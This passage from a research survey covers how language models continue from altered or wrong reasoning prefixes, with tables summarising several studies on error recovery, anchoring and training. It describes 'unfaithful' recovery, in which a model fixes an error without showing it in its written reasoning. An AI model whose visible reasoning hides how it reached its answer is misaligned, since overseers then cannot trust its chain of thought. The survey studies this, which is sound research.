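| 4 | 20 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 18 | 36 | 36 | 40 |

In the two rows with 20 in the prefix, a model that recalls the answer gives 36 both times, and a model that continues from the prefix gives 40 both times. A model that works from the question switches from 36 to 40, whether it corrects the prefix or ignores it. None of the rows can detect template matching, because a model that puts the latest number into a familiar form gives the same answers as one that understands the prefix and continues from it.

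Researchers seem to have published few tests, if any, that change both the question and the prefix. The closest work changes only the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that when intermediate results in a chain were replaced on two tasks, the later steps and the final answer often changed to match. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes inserting an altered version of the question, or of an answer option, partway through the reasoning. One of its two scoring categories covers reasoning that continues as if the inserted text weren't there, so that category doesn't distinguish a model that silently corrects the text from one that ignores it.

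### Inserted mistakes in 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested altered prefixes as well as truncated ones. A second model rewrote one sentence of a chain to introduce a mistake. The tested model continued from that sentence and gave a final answer, and the researchers recorded how often this matched its original answer. They scored each task by the area over the curve, as they had for truncation, so a higher score means the answer changed more often.

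The score was 0.52 on the algebra problems in AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, and between 0.20 and 0.23 on HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. It was lower on OpenBookQA (0.15), ARC Challenge (0.11) and ARC Easy (0.07). The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as under truncation, and every score was higher.

In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence had 20% instead of 24%. The model multiplied correctly and got 6%, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picked the nearest option in such cases, although here the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly nearer to 6%.

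These scores measure how often the answer changed, not how often it changed in the way the mistake implied. The model also wrote new text after the altered sentence, so some answers would have changed even without a mistake, which raises the scores. Restarting the model from unaltered prefixes would show how often this happens. But up to a fifth of the rewritten sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would lower the scores.

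### Which errors models correct

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined what models do when they reach the right answer despite an error in the prefix. The researchers changed numbers in correct reasoning chains for school word problems and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it forward.

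The GPT-4 experiment compared three kinds of error. In the pen problem, a copying error would be writing that Maya gives away 5 pens, which the model can check against the question. A calculation error would be writing "24 − 6 = 20", where the correct value has not appeared earlier. A propagated error would repeat the 20 in the next step. The table shows how often GPT-4 still reached the correct answer.

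| Problem set | Copying error | Calculation error | Propagated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3% | 77.7% | 32.5% |
| ASDiv | 97.4% | 74.3% | 52.7% |
| SVAMP | 97.7% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| GSM8K | 95.0% | 78.6% | 26.4% |

These problem sets are public, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of the answers. But if the model had only recalled them, it would have done about equally well in all three columns. The steep drop when the error appears twice suggests that the model weighs the prefix against the rest of the context.

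The models also recovered more often from larger errors, because an implausible number is easier to catch. On GSM8K, adding 101 rather than 1 to a number raised the recovery rate from 79.0% to 97.8% for GPT-4, from 67.7% to 89.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 31.7% to 79.3% for Llama 3.

Yee and colleagues also replaced ten characters of ordinary text before the error with random ones. The random characters gave no information about the right number, yet Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from 62–70% to 98–100%. The model almost never mentioned an error. The most likely explanation is that the damaged text made it rely less on the prefix and more on its own solution, which it evidently had available.

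The researchers called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value immediately afterwards. They called it unfaithful if the model continued with correct numbers without visibly fixing the error, for example by writing "half of 18 is 9" straight after "20 pens remain". When the wrong number on GSM8K was off by only 1, GPT-4 recovered faithfully in 50.7% of its responses and Claude 3 Opus in 2.7%, although their total recovery rates were fairly close.

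How often a model follows an altered step varies with the difficulty of the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in reasoning chains that had led to a correct answer, cut each chain there and let the model continue. They counted error propagation, in which the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer. The columns run from the easiest set to the hardest for Gemma 2. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

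| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The three sets needed different kinds of alteration, so results are easier to compare within one kind. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma followed the error 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task. The model can apparently solve easy problems without the altered step, but on hard ones it depends more on the prefix and is less able to detect errors.

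Part of the rise on BIG-Bench Hard comes from faulty scoring. When two people checked a random sample, they found error propagation of 24% on that set, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the sets stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

Jia and Mu also tried to sort the remaining continuations into those that corrected the altered step and those that silently bypassed it. They used a language model as a judge, and it labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of these continuations as bypassing the error, depending on which of four versions of the instructions it was given. An answer of 36 is therefore hard to interpret, even with the model's full text, unless the experimenter defines correction very precisely. By contrast, two human annotators with a shared definition agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500.

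Asking the model whether its prefix was changed is not a reliable alternative. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes a test in which models continued from the first half of their own chain of thought, altered in half of the cases, and had to report any change they suspected. Their accuracy was at best modestly above chance and often below it. While reasoning, they may have failed to follow the instruction to report changes, so the result doesn't show that the alterations had no effect on them.

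Reasoning models, too, tend to adopt a manipulated calculation result even when the steps leading to it are correct, according to *Process or Result?* (2025). A model continuing from "24 − 6 = 20" is in the same situation.

Other results are more favourable. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the chains of thought of nine reasoning models, including wrong steps, invented facts and random characters. For most kinds of change, a majority of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer on nearly all problems. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and recovering from noise or misleading text could more than triple the length of the chain.

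All nine models could already solve every problem in that test, which makes recovery easier. Some of the supposedly wrong steps may also have been right. In one published example, the task is to find a two-digit number N for which putting a 5 in front gives a number 12 less than 9N. The step labeled incorrect is that 500 + N is 12 less than 9N, which is true and leads to the answer, 64.

Rewording a chain without changing its content lowered accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues found that the reworded chains had fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and that these expressions helped the models recover. A fluent, confident prefix may therefore be harder for a model to correct than a hesitant one with the same error.

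### Text from another problem

Changing a single value leaves most of the prefix useful. Li and Goyal made a more drastic change by inserting reasoning about a different problem. Following that reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so the model has to abandon it and return to the original question. They called the success rate "recoverability".

Each of fifteen models received the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its own chain for a problem, followed by "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of a chain it had written for another problem. The model continued from there. The shared set had 200 mathematics problems that all fifteen models had solved in eight out of eight unaided attempts, so any failure was very likely due to the inserted text.

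The models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, but their rates varied widely. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4% of cases and LIMO-32B in 29.3%. AM-Thinking-32B had the second-lowest rate, 33.4%, although it had the highest average score of the fifteen on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Evidently, a model that solves problems well unaided isn't necessarily good at dropping an irrelevant line of reasoning. Results were similar when the distracting text came from other models, so its style doesn't explain the differences.

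Recovery was lowest when the text was inserted at the start. Across the fifteen models, it averaged 56% there, 77% when the text came after a fifth of the original chain, and 80–81% at the three later positions. R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rose from 21.0% at the start to 70.5% at the 20% mark.

This is surprising, because models mostly restate the question at the start of a chain and do little work on it. Li and Goyal suggest that the restatement keeps the later reasoning on the right problem. The recovery rate hardly changed after the 20% mark. If earlier progress helped models recover, the rate should have kept climbing as they had more of their own work to return to.

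To test the idea, they reran the experiment with the first paragraph of the original chain always in place. Recovery at the start rose from 56% to 85%, and twelve of the fifteen models averaged at least 83.5% over all positions. LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B also improved but stayed below 60%.

The restatement probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Average recovery also went up by 9 to 11 points at the 20%, 40% and 60% positions, where the prefix already contained the model's original opening. Something else in the second run must have made recovery easier there, and may have done so at the start too. At the 80% position, recovery fell slightly, from 81% to 79%.

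The finding matters for any completion test that begins the reasoning with a guide model's text, because the tested model then doesn't write its own opening. A simple precaution would be to let the tested model restate the question before the guide's steps begin.

### Wrong partial chains from another model

A wrong prefix can also come from a weaker model's attempt at the same problem. Ballon and colleagues cut a weaker model's reasoning chain at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, made the model answer at that point, and kept the cases where it was wrong. They then gave the same prefix to a stronger model. The rescue rate is how often the stronger model answered correctly, and the anchoring rate is how often it repeated the weaker model's wrong answer. The two rates don't add up to 100% because the stronger model can also choose a different wrong option.

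The table gives the range across pairs of models for the shortest and longest prefixes.

| Benchmark and mode | Rescue, 20% | Rescue, 80% | Anchoring, 20% | Anchoring, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, forced answer | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, free continuation | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, forced answer | 13.9–29.5% | 9.2–23.9% | 28.3–42.2% | 56.6–74.8% |
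| MMLU-Pro, free continuation | 46.4–69.4% | 21.2–45.4% | 14.2–23.9% | 40.2–60.3% |

Correcting a wrong line of reasoning usually takes further writing. Averaged over the four prefix lengths, free continuation produced a rescue rate 16 to 43 points higher than a forced answer did, depending on the models and the benchmark. When forced to answer on GPQA Diamond, the stronger models did little better than guessing.

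Rescue became rarer and anchoring more common as the prefix grew. A longer prefix contains more reasoning in favour of the wrong answer, but the set of questions also changes with the prefix length. After 20% of its chain, the weaker model may be wrong only because it has barely started, and the prefix may contain no error. After 80%, the remaining questions are mostly ones the weaker model never gets right, and these are harder for the stronger model too. Following the same questions across all four lengths would separate the two effects.

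Tests for anchoring have a similar problem. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option, and both models may pick it independently. An experimenter can attribute the repeated answer to the prefix only if they also know how often the stronger model chooses that option without the prefix.

### Following and correcting

A model that reasons well should build on valid steps and reject invalid ones, so a test of reasoning has to measure both. A model that continues from whatever it reads will build on every valid step but never correct an invalid one. LIMO-32B comes close to this. When Li and Goyal gave it correct openings to problems it could already solve, it finished 98.1% of them, but it recovered from only 29.3% of the distractions.

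A model that ignores every prefix recovers on every problem it can solve unaided and gains nothing from correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B's 98.4% recovery rate could come from careful checking or from ignoring the prefix. Its results on hard problems don't show which, because leaked answers may account for almost all of its apparent gain from longer correct prefixes.

The experimenter therefore has to measure the success rate on the same problems with no prefix, with a correct prefix and with an altered one. If the model ignores prefixes, all three rates are equal. If it follows them without checking them, the correct prefix raises success and the altered one lowers it. If it checks them, the correct prefix raises success and the altered one lowers it only slightly. The problems must be hard enough that the model sometimes fails without a prefix, but not so hard that it can't spot the error.

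Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, report all three rates. They wanted to get more out of problems that a model already solves almost every time. Reinforcement learning on these problems improves the model little because nearly every attempt earns the same reward. They took 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts, and found a wrong attempt at each. They used the opening of that attempt as the prefix, usually cutting it where the model still succeeded about half the time, and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer from there. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems.

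To see how the training affected recovery, they chose 131 problems from MATH500 that every model in the comparison solved on some attempts but not all. Each model continued from the openings of its own wrong and correct attempts. The table shows accuracy with no prefix and with the first 30% of an attempt as the prefix.

| Training | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
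| Ordinary, same problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong prefixes, length chosen for each problem | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong prefixes, all cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Accuracy kept falling for all five models as the wrong prefix grew longer. That alone says little about how they reason. Bachmann and colleagues proved that the average solve rate can't fall along a model's own correct chains. By the same argument, it can't rise along the failed ones, where it equals

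(X₀ − E[Xₜ²]) / (1 − X₀)

Here Xₜ is again the solve rate after t tokens. The result holds exactly for cuts after a fixed number of tokens, and roughly for the percentage cuts that Kim and colleagues used. The comparison between models is more informative. A wrong prefix lowered the starting model's score by 12.0 points, but lowered the scores of the two models trained on wrong prefixes by only 6.5 and 3.3 points.

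The training made correct prefixes somewhat less helpful. They raised accuracy by 20.0 points for the starting model, but by only 12.1 and 12.3 points for the two specially trained models. For the model whose prefix length varied by problem, the harm from wrong prefixes and the benefit from correct ones both shrank by roughly 40–45%, as expected if the model had simply learned to rely less on any prefix. For the model with prefixes cut at half length, the harm shrank by 73% and the benefit by 39%, which suggests that it also became somewhat better at telling wrong reasoning from right. With only 131 problems, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

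Training can make a model better at both following correct prefixes and correcting flawed ones. Reinforcement learning did this for Li and Goyal's two small models, raising their recoverability by 15.3 and 28.9 points. The models had first been trained to imitate AM-Thinking-32B. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation showed them only successful solutions, while reinforcement learning also exposed them to their own failed attempts and rewarded them for recovering.
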